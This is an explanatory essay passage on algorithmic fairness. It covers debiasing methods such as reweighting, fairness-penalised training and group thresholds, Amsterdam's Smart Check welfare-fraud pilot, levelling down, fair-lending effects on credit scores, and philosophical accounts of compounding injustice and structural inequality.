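A faulty claim from group A gets a weight of (0.5 × 0.5)/0.3 = 0.83, and a correct one gets (0.5 × 0.5)/0.2 = 1.25. The weights are reversed for group B. After weighting, the 60 faulty claims from group A count as 50, and so do the 40 from group B, so the model is less likely to treat signs of belonging to group A as signs of error. This is an improvement if investigators had been harsher on group A, but the developer has discarded accurate information if group A's claims really did contain more errors.

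In-processing changes what training tries to achieve. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, combine a decision-maker's losses with unfairness in one quantity to minimise:

$$(1-\lambda) \times \text{loss} + \lambda \times \text{unfairness}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much weight fairness gets. Suppose one model misclassifies 10% of people, with a gap of 20 points between the groups' error rates, and another misclassifies 12%, with a gap of 5 points. If $\lambda$ is 0, only overall error counts, so training selects the first model. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, the first scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 and the second scores 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 5 = 10.6, so training selects the second because its score is lower.

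Post-processing doesn't require retraining, so customers can apply it to a model they bought. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) shows how to get equalized odds from an existing score by setting a different threshold for each group and, if necessary, making some decisions at random.

### A different threshold for each group

Suppose the city now scores 1,000 new claims from each group and investigates every claim that scores above 0.5. The scores are calibrated, so 60% of the claims with a score of 0.6 contain errors.

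| Score | Claims in group A | Claims in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 250 | 300 |
| 0.4 | 250 | 500 |
| 0.6 | 250 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 250 | 100 |
| Claims with errors | 500 | 400 |

Among people whose claims are correct, the city investigates 30% in group A and 10% in group B. It can equalize these false positive rates by raising group A's threshold to 0.7.

| | Group A, threshold 0.5 | Group A, threshold 0.7 | Group B, threshold 0.5 |
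|---|---|---|---|
| Claims investigated | 500 | 250 | 200 |
| Faulty claims found | 350 | 200 | 140 |
| Correct claims investigated | 150 | 50 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 60% | 65% |
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 80% | 70% |

The change spares 250 people in group A an investigation. Of these, 100 had made no mistake and clearly gain. The other 150 had made one, and most of them probably gain too, at the taxpayer's expense, though some may end up in debt when the mistake is discovered later. Nothing changes for group B, but its members can now complain that the city investigates them at a score of 0.6 but not people in group A with the same score. The change also ends predictive parity, which held before.

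The city could also have equalized the rates by investigating more people in group B. If it randomly picked 200 of the 500 claims with a score of 0.4, it would find 80 more faulty claims and investigate 120 more correct ones. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 30%. An auditor who looked only at the gap between the rates would find none in either version, but this one would put 120 more people with correct claims under investigation without sparing anyone else.

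### Easier to fix than people

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan worked on both the hospital study and the proof that fairness conditions conflict. He nevertheless argues, in a New York Times article quoted in Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI*, that discrimination by an algorithm "can be more readily discovered and more easily fixed" than discrimination by people.

In practice, a model's decisions are easier to test and change than a caseworker's. An auditor can give a model the same claim a thousand times, changing one detail each time, but a caseworker would soon notice the repetition. A developer can also rerun last year's claims under a new rule before it affects anyone. If the rule works, one edit changes every future decision. Training a hundred caseworkers might change how a few of them decide, and it would be hard to identify which ones had changed.

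Debiasing has had some successes. The maker of the hospital tool removed most of the measured bias by changing a label, and three face analysis companies greatly reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women within months of an audit. Meta changed how it delivers housing adverts after a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department. Its new system is designed to bring the mix of people who see an advert closer to the mix in the audience that the advertiser selected. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that the system reduced the disparity in tests with real adverts.

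The same evaluation found that the fix raised the cost of reaching each person, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. The researchers' own method reached more people in every group at a lower cost, so the extra expense was avoidable. They also criticise the settlement for counting how often an advert appears instead of how many people see it. If 100 men see an advert once and 20 women see it five times each, both groups count as 100 views, but five times as many men have seen it.

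Mullainathan's argument depends on someone having access to the algorithm and a reason to examine it. Cathy O'Neil, who audits AI systems, complained to Axios that citizens have no power to examine the systems companies use. A company's good intentions aren't enough either, since pymetrics tried to remove adverse impact from its models and researchers still found it in 82 positions. In the same Axios article, Abeba Birhane objects that developers should first ask whether a tool is necessary.

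### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Few organisations have tried harder than the city of Amsterdam to debias an algorithm. The Netherlands had good reason to be careful, because a national system for detecting childcare benefit fraud had helped to wrongly accuse nearly 35,000 parents, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes what the city did next, based on an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

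Caseworkers in Amsterdam screened every welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted a model, Smart Check, to do the screening with fewer investigations and a larger share of them justified. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. A council of benefit recipients and advocates had helped to get age removed through its advice, but it still asked the city to stop because it considered the system disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

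Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives several measures of the first model's treatment of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

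The city chose to equalize the third measure, the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. By the fourth, the false positive rate, which counts only applicants with nothing to investigate, it was 70% more likely. The second gap is larger because the figures imply that only 40% of the non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, compared with 53% of the Dutch. If the city had lowered the third measure to 13.7% for both groups, 34% of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate would still have been flagged, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

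The city reweighted its training data to correct the bias by nationality. Among faulty applications, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western nationalities. It did the reverse for applications without faults. It then tested the new model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. In spring and summer 2023 it tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The table shows which applicants each process was more likely to flag wrongly.

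| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% (non-Western, nearly double) | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, on the older applications | Nearly equal | Men, about as before |
| Reweighted model, live | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The reweighting worked in the test, but the bias reversed in live use. Lighthouse Reports found no clear explanation. More than half of the training records were applications worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of applicants, so the threshold was probably too low for live use. That would explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why the bias reversed.

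Chance may have played a part, because a difference of 22% isn't always statistically significant. For example, if the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, z would be 1.4, below the usual threshold of 1.96.

Accounts of the pilot's performance conflict. According to Lighthouse Reports, it mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports that the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Performance is hard to judge partly because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had no human decisions from the same months to compare it with.

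In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot because the city couldn't be certain that the model didn't discriminate. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that completely preventing discrimination in algorithms is almost impossible, partly because it can only really be established after it has happened. The city couldn't have been certain that its caseworkers didn't discriminate either, but it went back to them even though its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. A month before the pilot was stopped, the city's executive had agreed with its auditors, in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in algorithms.

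Smart Check thus supports Mullainathan's argument about finding bias, but not about fixing it. The city found the model's bias quickly, and found the caseworkers' bias only because it was testing the model. Fixing the model's bias permanently proved much harder than finding it.

### Gaps that hide and gaps that return

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting by nationality could leave women with a migration background worse off. This can happen whenever a correction is based only on the averages of large groups. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of Western men, 20% of Western women, 20% of non-Western men and 10% of non-Western women. If the four groups are the same size, the average rate is 15% for men, for women, for Western people and for non-Western people, so an audit that checks sex and nationality separately finds no gap.

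Amsterdam's first model was more likely to wrongly flag parents than other applicants. Reweighting by nationality widened this gap, which the city hadn't checked.

Checking combinations of traits is the obvious precaution, but the groups soon become too small. Dividing 1,600 applications by sex, two categories of nationality, parenthood and three age bands gives 24 groups with an average of 67 people. If the model wrongly flags 10% of them, that is about seven people per group, which is too few to distinguish bias from chance. An auditor can choose the most worrying combinations in advance and collect more data on those.

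A gap can also return when the population being scored changes. In the threshold example, suppose that a year later 200 of the 250 people in group A with a score of 0.8 have been replaced by people with a score of 0.2. Group A's false positive rate falls from 10% to 1.6%, while group B's stays at 10%. The scores are still perfectly calibrated and the software hasn't changed, but under the special threshold that the city introduced to protect group A, a blameless person in group B is now six times as likely to face an investigation as one in group A.

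Any correction tuned to one population carries this risk, which is greater when the training data contain only people someone already suspected. A city can reduce it by investigating a small random sample of applications, which shows what the whole population looks like, and by first running the model silently on current cases. Amsterdam did run its model silently, but on applications at least a year old when the pilot began. A city also needs to decide before launch how large a gap would make it stop using the model, and to keep measuring the gap afterward.

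### Levelling down

In one version of the threshold example, the city investigates 120 more blameless people. This is *levelling down*, a term Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell use in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) for closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. They think it is common because most methods are designed to shrink a gap while keeping as much overall accuracy as possible, which doesn't rule out harming the better-off group.

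Suppose software finds 90 of 100 cancers in group A and 70 of 100 in group B. A developer could equalize the two at 80 by making the software more sensitive for group B and less sensitive for group A. Lowering sensitivity for group A causes ten more missed cancers in that group and doesn't help find any in group B.

Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest *minimum rate constraints* instead. A hospital might require the software to find at least 85% of cancers in every group. The developer would then lower the threshold for group B until the software found 85, and leave group A at 90. Doctors would find 15 more cancers than before, but group B would have more false alarms, and a gap of five points would remain between the groups.

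That remaining gap will bother anyone who thinks equality matters in itself, and someone has to justify choosing 85% over 80% or 90%. The approach also helps less when the benefit is scarce. If a clinic has 100 appointments, it can't give group B more without giving group A fewer. But this isn't the levelling down that Mittelstadt and colleagues object to, because the appointments group A loses go to group B.

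According to the evaluation of Meta's advertising system, the Meta settlement permitted levelling down because the company could meet its targets by showing housing adverts to fewer people overall. A regulator could prevent this by setting a minimum number of people reached in each group as well as a maximum gap between groups.

### Loans that lower credit scores

A fix that gives a disadvantaged group more of what it asked for can still harm that group. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a bank whose loans change borrowers' credit scores, which rise when borrowers repay and fall when they default.

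Suppose repaying adds 50 points and defaulting costs 100. For a borrower who repays with probability $\rho$, the expected change is

$$\Delta = 50\rho - 100(1-\rho)$$

which is positive if $\rho$ is above 67%. The bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it wants borrowers with a probability of at least 80%. Of 100 applicants in group A, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 40% chance. In group B, 70% of applicants have a 90% chance and the rest have a 40% chance.

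The bank then has to follow demographic parity, lending to the same share of each group, and it picks the most profitable share.

| Policy | Loans per 100 applicants in group A | Change in group A's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 20 | +7 |
| Equal lending rates, group B twice as large | 40 | +8 |
| Equal lending rates, group B ten times as large | 70 | −4 |

The size of group B matters because the bank can equalize the rates by lending more to group A or less to group B. When group B is ten times as large, turning away its reliable borrowers would cost more than making bad loans to group A. The bank therefore lends to 30 people in group A who will probably default, and each of them can expect to lose 40 points.

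Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity, which requires a bank to lend to both groups at the same rate, can lower the disadvantaged group's average credit score. This can happen when the group is a small enough part of the population and its average would fall if the bank lent to it at the other group's rate. Lending for profit alone never lowers a group's average as long as the bank has more to lose from a default than the borrower does. Requiring equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in each group, is sometimes safer than demographic parity and sometimes worse. It can lead the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would for profit alone.

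The danger is smaller if the bank underestimates how often the group repays. Suppose the 60 applicants with the lowest estimates in group A would actually repay 80% of the time. Each loan to one of them would then raise the borrower's score by 20 points on average, and the policy of 70 loans would raise the group's average score by 14 points instead of lowering it by 4. So whether the constraint helps or hurts the group can depend on measurement error, which the bank can't detect from its own scores.

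Liu and colleagues suggest instead choosing the lending rate that raises the group's scores most, within a limit on how much profit the bank gives up. In the example, that means 40 loans. To do this, the bank must predict accurately how loans affect people, which is harder than counting loans. The model also follows borrowers for only one round, assumes that a refusal doesn't affect a person's score, and leaves out any other effects a loan might have on someone's life.

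Valdrighi and colleagues (November 2026) use a similar model to show that a fairer policy can also cost a lender less once borrowers' scores have changed. Under a rule that never lowers any group's acceptance rate, this happens if lending to disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point leaves them cheaper to serve next time than refusing them would. If the rule can also reduce lending to the advantaged group, the lender's gain on one group has to outweigh its loss on the other. They also warn lenders who judge themselves by predictive accuracy that it can improve because borrowers have sunk so far into debt that their next default is easy to foresee.

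### Using race and sex to correct for them

Nearly all of these methods require data on the traits that they are meant to stop people from being discriminated against for. Amsterdam needed to know the nationality of people in its training records, though the finished model didn't use nationality. Separate thresholds require more data, because the decision-maker has to know the group of every new applicant.

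Debiasing can still depend on a trait that is left out of the decision. When decisions can't use group membership, the method in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) trains a second model to predict it from a person's other data. A bank that doesn't ask about race may therefore have to guess it. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) points out that the standard method of setting thresholds assumes that everyone's true group is known. If the bank guesses wrong for one applicant in five, those applicants get the threshold set for another group.

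Asking people directly has its own problems. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* reports that answers are often incomplete or unreliable. It also reports that many companies prefer not to ask, because a record of people's race could expose them to liability if it revealed discrimination they had no plan to correct. People also have reasons to refuse, since a list of applicants' religions or sexual orientations can leak, or a later owner can use it for something else.

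European data protection law generally forbids organisations to process data on race, religion or sexual orientation, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds an exception for developers of high-risk systems who strictly need such data to detect and correct bias, and requires them to delete it afterwards. Even when developers may use this data to measure a gap, the law limits how they may close it. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie TUe* (2026), a Dutch research report, defines a protected trait as one that nobody may use to distinguish between people without an objective justification, so a city that set a separate threshold for each nationality would need such a justification. In the United States, Title VII has since 1991 forbidden employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests.

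Privacy law can also keep outside auditors from seeing the evidence. Amsterdam gave the journalists its model and code, but European rules prevented it from sharing records of how the model had scored real applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the journalists instead wrote tests, and city officials ran them on the real records and shared only the totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

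## Can an accurate, debiased system still deepen inequality?

Amsterdam tried to build a model that would wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often. Some critics of algorithms have a complaint that would survive even if a model never flagged anyone wrongly. It rests on three premises:

- Past injustice left some groups with less wealth, worse health or poorer schooling, and these differences are real.
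- An accurate model uses such differences to predict who will repay a loan, do a job well or commit a crime.
- Institutions that act on the predictions withhold money, jobs or freedom from people with bad scores.

If all of this is true, accurate predictions will, on average, further disadvantage people who are already disadvantaged, even if nobody makes a mistake. As Eidelson (2021) writes in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, "Disadvantage, in other words, is disadvantageous." Few people would deny that such differences exist or that a good model will detect them. Institutions vary much more in what they do with the predictions.

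### A loan and a ZIP code

Suppose 100 white people and 100 Black people apply to a bank for mortgages. Landlords and lenders once kept Black families out of the north of the city, so 80 of the white applicants live there but only 20 of the Black applicants do. The rest live in the south. Northern houses have gained more value, so 80% of northern applicants have savings, compared with 40% of southern ones. In both areas, people with savings repay 95% of the time and people without savings 80% of the time, whatever their race.

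The bank's model uses only each applicant's ZIP code (an American postal area). It predicts that 92% of northerners will repay (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80) and 86% of southerners (0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 80). Both figures are correct for both races. The bank requires 90%, so it lends to everyone in the north and nobody in the south. If the bank asked about savings instead of ZIP codes, it would lend to everyone who had savings.

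| What the bank uses | White applicants who get loans | Black applicants who get loans | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP code | 80 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Savings | 72 | 48 | 0.67 |

Suppose also that a mortgage leaves the average borrower $50,000 better off after ten years. With ZIP codes, white applicants gain $40,000 on average and Black applicants $10,000, so the wealth gap between them grows by $30,000. With savings, the average gains are $36,000 and $24,000, and the gap grows by $12,000.

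The more accurate model therefore deepens inequality, but by less than the model it replaced. People will call it harmful if they compare it with equal gains, but progress if they compare it with the bank's old policy.

### When is a ZIP code a proxy for race?

US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, and a lender who used ZIP codes to get around the law would plainly be cheating. The bank in the example isn't trying to do that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four accounts of what makes a neutral trait a proxy for race or sex. One of its other examples is a hiring model that marks down graduates of certain women's colleges.

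| A trait is a proxy if | ZIP code in lending | Women's college in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| It overlaps closely with the group | Perhaps: 80% of the southern applicants are Black | Perhaps: nearly all the graduates are women, but most women studied elsewhere |
| It predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the group | No: it also carries information about wealth | Yes, if the teaching there makes no difference |
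| Past injustice explains why it picks out these people | Yes: housing discrimination | Arguably: other colleges used to exclude women |
| Somebody uses it in order to select by group | Only if the bank means to | Only if the employer means to |

In 1979, the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans preference for civil service jobs. Almost all veterans were men, but the Court declined to treat veteran status as a proxy for sex, partly because many men were not veterans either, and partly because it found no evidence that legislators had wanted to keep women out.

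Many people feel that a ZIP code must be a proxy for race. It is one under the account based on past injustice, but so are savings. In the example, 72% of white applicants and 48% of Black applicants have savings, and the gap comes from the same housing discrimination. A bank that had to ignore both ZIP codes and savings would know almost nothing about who could repay. Calling a trait a proxy therefore doesn't settle whether a lender may use it. That requires an argument about what is wrong with relying on the effects of injustice.

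### Compounding injustice

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman makes such an argument in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020). The paper focuses on what Suresh and Guttag call historical bias, where injustice has shaped the facts that the data accurately record. For example, if a state underfunds a school, its pupils' low test scores may still be accurate.

On Hellman's account, someone compounds an injustice by taking it, or its direct effects, as a reason for a decision that leaves the victim worse off. Women who have suffered domestic abuse are more likely to die in a given year, so a life insurer that aims only to price risk accurately will charge them more. The insurer didn't commit the abuse, but on this account it compounds the injustice by choosing to charge more because of it.

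Collecting more data may not help. In another of Hellman's examples, employers have passed over a man named Darnell because he is Black, so his salary is low. A lender worries that relying on income will exclude people like him and switches to credit history, health and marital status. But discrimination could have affected all three, since low pay makes bills harder to pay, stress is bad for health, and men with low salaries are less likely to marry.

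Hellman treats the fact that refusing Darnell a loan would compound an injustice as one reason against refusing, which other reasons can outweigh. It may change the decision only for applicants who fall just short. Hellman also wants developers to search for predictors that injustice has affected less. If a model performs much worse without the tainted predictors, that shows how much it relied on them.

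Hellman is less sure about misfortune. Suppose a parole board's model gives a prisoner a worse score because his father and brother are in prison. Perhaps nobody has wronged him, but many people would be just as uneasy about counting their imprisonment against him. Hellman leaves open whether this unease is justified.

### Patterned inequality

Eidelson thinks Hellman has identified the right cases but the wrong reason. Suppose a state refuses early release to prisoners who score badly on a test of violent tendencies, and one of them would have passed if he hadn't been abused as a child. Using the abuse itself against him would seem wrong, but the state cares only about his tendencies, which would matter just as much if no child had ever been abused. Eidelson sees no special wrong in treating him like other prisoners who are equally dangerous, equally badly off and no more to blame.

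For Eidelson, the main problem is *patterned inequality*, which exists when the worse-off members of a society come disproportionately from a visible group. The pattern makes the same amount of inequality more harmful in several ways. If employers learn that a group tends to have fewer skills, they may stop looking closely at its members, who then have less reason to acquire skills. Where neighbourhoods and friendships follow racial lines, when one person loses a job, everyone around them also loses a job contact. If the group carries a stigma, the rest of society may regard its troubles as normal. As an example, Eidelson contrasts the public response to crack cocaine in Black communities with the response to opioids in white ones.

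Selecting the best candidates can sustain a pattern of inequality even if the selector predicts their performance perfectly. Real predictions are imperfect and make the pattern worse. Future top performers from poor schools have less in common with past top performers than those from rich schools do, so a cautious employer will miss them more often. Eidelson therefore argues that institutions should consider the overall pattern their choices produce, and sometimes depart from a strict ranking to weaken that pattern.

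The two accounts disagree about particular people. A rich woman who has just immigrated from Nigeria may never have suffered the injustices that hold back Black Americans, so Hellman's principle gives an employer little reason to favour her, though hiring her could still weaken the racial pattern that concerns Eidelson. Hellman's principle gives more reason to favour a white applicant from an underfunded rural school, whose hiring would not weaken that pattern. Eidelson's account still gives some reason to help that applicant, because he accepts a general reason not to add to the burdens of people who are badly off through no fault of their own, but he gives it only a supporting role.

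Hellman replied that the disagreement may just reflect different intuitions. Eidelson's account is probably easier for an institution to use, because a bank can count who gets its loans but can rarely trace how one applicant came to have no savings. But the account depends on a prediction about society that, as Eidelson admits, can turn out to be false.

### Harm without a culprit

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young gave the name *structural injustice* to harm that many people produce together by acting in ordinary, lawful ways. Suppose a clinic's model accurately predicts that some patients have a 40% chance of missing an appointment, and the clinic books two of them into the same slot. If one shows up, there is a 60% chance that the other does too, and then one of them has to wait. Most of these patients depend on an unreliable bus or have employers who won't give them time off.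 After a few long waits, some stop coming and get sicker, even though the bus company, the employers and the clinic all have defensible reasons for what they do.

*Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* (Lin and Chen, 2022) uses health care to argue that AI bias is a form of structural injustice, which arises when AI systems combine with other social factors to worsen existing inequalities. *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (Kasirzadeh, 2022) argues that fairness research overlooks such injustice because its measures come mostly from theories of *distributive justice*, which concern who gets what. Equal waiting times for Black and white patients would satisfy such a measure even if the bus remained unreliable. Kasirzadeh calls for a "responsible algorithmic fairness" that takes structural injustice into account.

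This view explains why looking for a single biased component can be pointless, but it is less helpful for deciding who should act first. If everybody shares responsibility for the patients' waits, each party can leave the problem to the others. The clinic, at least, could easily use the same prediction to decide who gets a free taxi.

### The case against debiasing as a programme

Andrew Selbst and colleagues argued in 2019 that *abstraction*, one of computer scientists' most useful habits, causes mistakes when they apply it to fairness. Abstraction means treating a component as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring everything around it. A developer can then make the box fair but miss what happens when a judge overrides its output, another city installs it for a different purpose, or people change their behaviour because of it. Selbst and colleagues recommend that developers study the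 whole arrangement of people, rules and software before deciding what to build.

Correcting a system's errors can leave other sources of inequality in place, as a case from the University of Southern California shows. The university used software that watches students through their webcams during exams and flags suspicious behaviour. A task force found that it made more errors for students with dark skin, as Johnson (2023) recounts in *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems*. Better face detection might fix that, but the software would still flag a student whose little brother walked in, and poorer students are less likely to have a quiet room. Nor would it change the fact that the university wanted the software partly because it taught large classes with few staff.

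Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum worried in 2018 that fixing bias diverts attention from whether a system should exist at all. Their example was face recognition, where recognizing darker-skinned women more accurately can mean surveilling them more effectively. They argued that an institution should justify a system before trying to improve it, and be prepared to drop it. That order makes sense, but attention to bias doesn't always distract from whether a system should exist. In 2019, the year after Gender Shades was published, San Francisco banned its city agencies from using face recognition, and findings of racial bias were part of the argument for the ban.

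*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) makes the most detailed proposal. Suppose that 30 of 100 Black defendants and 20 of 100 white defendants would reoffend, and that a tool identifies exactly those people. Because it makes no errors, the conflict between equal error rates and predictive parity disappears. If a court jails everyone the tool flags, it will still jail 50% more Black defendants than white ones. Green accepts that the groups differ in risk even after allowing for skewed arrests, and attributes the difference to past and present discrimination. Time in jail makes people less employable, so jailing people according to risk may also widen the difference.

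Green recommends two kinds of reform. One is to reduce the disparities that exist before the decision, such as unequal schools. The other is to lower the stakes of the decision, so that a bad score does less damage. For college admissions, that would mean creating more ways to live comfortably without a degree.

Green is partly right to call this an escape from the impossibility of fairness. Removing the disparities would end the mathematical conflict, but lowering the stakes would only make the conflict less important. Releasing dangerous people also puts others at risk, and the victims often live in the same neighbourhoods as the defendants.

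Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, objects to the phrase "societal bias", which developers often use for any problem in the world their data describe. The phrase doesn't specify which arrangement produces the disadvantage, who gains from it, or what should replace it. A lender could remove all bias and still prey equally on customers of every race. Giving men and women the same chance of a job won't make much difference if women still do most of the unpaid work at home.

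Zajko wants institutions to name the inequality they are dealing with and the result they want. In Canada, for instance, the official goal is reconciliation, which involves land, culture and self-government, not just smaller gaps between indigenous and other citizens. Treating everyone identically could amount to assimilation. Zajko also wants technologists to refuse some projects. His advice is useful for a government but harder for a bank's data team to follow, since nobody elected the team to choose between rival visions of society, though Zajko would answer that building the usual model is also a political choice.

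In an article that Johnson discusses, Jenny Davis and colleagues propose changing the model through "algorithmic reparation", which in hiring could mean raising the scores of women and lowering those associated with white men. An American employer who did this would risk a disparate-treatment suit.

### What a lender can reply

A lender can't repair housing policy, desegregate a city or fund a school, and it would be strange to want private banks to decide how much redistribution a country needs. A lender that accepts extra losses also has to charge its other customers more, and may lose them to a rival that doesn't. To address this problem, Hellman suggests a law that binds all insurers at once, so that no company bears the extra cost alone. The limits on what a lender can do are therefore a better defence of one bank than of the rules for banking. They are a weaker defence still for banks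 that once refused to lend in Black neighbourhoods.

Ignoring real risk can also hurt borrowers. In the mortgage example, one in five applicants without savings would default and might lose their home. Eidelson says that if relaxed criteria led to enough foreclosures among Black borrowers, concern about patterned inequality would be a reason to prefer the stricter criteria, even though they leave a larger gap in lending. Liu and colleagues' model of credit scores produced a similar result. But a bank can do more than lend or refuse. If people without savings default mostly because they can't get through a bad month, the bank could let them skip three payments. If that raised their repayment rate from 80% to 91%, they would all qualify under the same 90% rule.

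Another reply is that the fair comparison is with human decisions. Loan officers and judges see the same unequal world, and some add their own prejudices. Hellman cites *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which compared judges' bail decisions in New York City with a model's. In one simulation, courts that followed the model could have jailed up to 42% fewer people with no increase in crime, and racial disparities could have fallen too. Kentucky's experience suggests that real judges wouldn't have followed the model so closely. Even so, a critic who stops a court from using a model has to say how judges will decide without it.

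Finally, better predictions can direct help to the people who need it, as the hospital's care programme was meant to do. A court could use risk scores to offer drug treatment or housing. Critics such as Green can accept this reply, because it changes what happens to people with high risk scores. But it works only if the treatment and housing exist, and a court with a good model and no budget for services will probably use the model to decide whom to jail.

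### Changing something other than the model

Several American reforms show the effects of changing resources or rules instead of predictions, but none included a direct comparison with a better model.

In the 1990s, the federal government held a lottery among families in high-poverty public housing. Some winners received vouchers usable only in low-poverty areas. Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz reported in 2016 that children who moved before they were 13 earned 31% more in their mid-twenties than comparable children whose families had no voucher. This supports the critics' view that where people live can hold them back and is not merely a sign of who they are. But children who moved as teenagers gained nothing and may have done slightly worse, and the parents earned no more than before. The vouchers would therefore have taken more than a decade to change a bank's applicants.

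After a court stopped its universities from considering race, Texas passed a law in 1997 that guaranteed students in the top tenth of their high school class a place at any public university, whatever their test scores. Sandra Black, Jeffrey Denning and Jesse Rothstein (2023) found that students from schools that had rarely sent anyone to the leading university became more likely to graduate and seem to have earned more. The students they displaced did about as well as they would have otherwise. In this case, relaxing the usual criteria didn't harm the people it was meant to help, though a struggling student can change course more easily than a family can recover from a foreclosure.

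The Texas rule relies on segregation, because it brings in more Black and Hispanic students only if they attend different schools from white students. It uses place to widen access, whereas the bank's ZIP codes restricted it. Legal scholars disagree about whether institutions may choose a neutral trait to widen access, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Insurance is the closest match to Hellman's argument. By 2015, 42 states had banned at least some kinds of insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence. Such rules are therefore politically possible, but the number of bans doesn't show whether victims ended up with cheaper cover or whether insurers found other ways to charge them more.

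In 2017 New Jersey reduced the consequences of an arrest by nearly abolishing money bail, and it also gave judges a risk tool. The state's courts compared one October day in 2012 with the same day in 2018 and found about 3,000 fewer Black people in jail, 1,500 fewer white people and 1,300 fewer Hispanic people. Some of the decline came before the law took effect. Black people made up 54% of those in jail on both days, so the racial mix alone doesn't show the decline.
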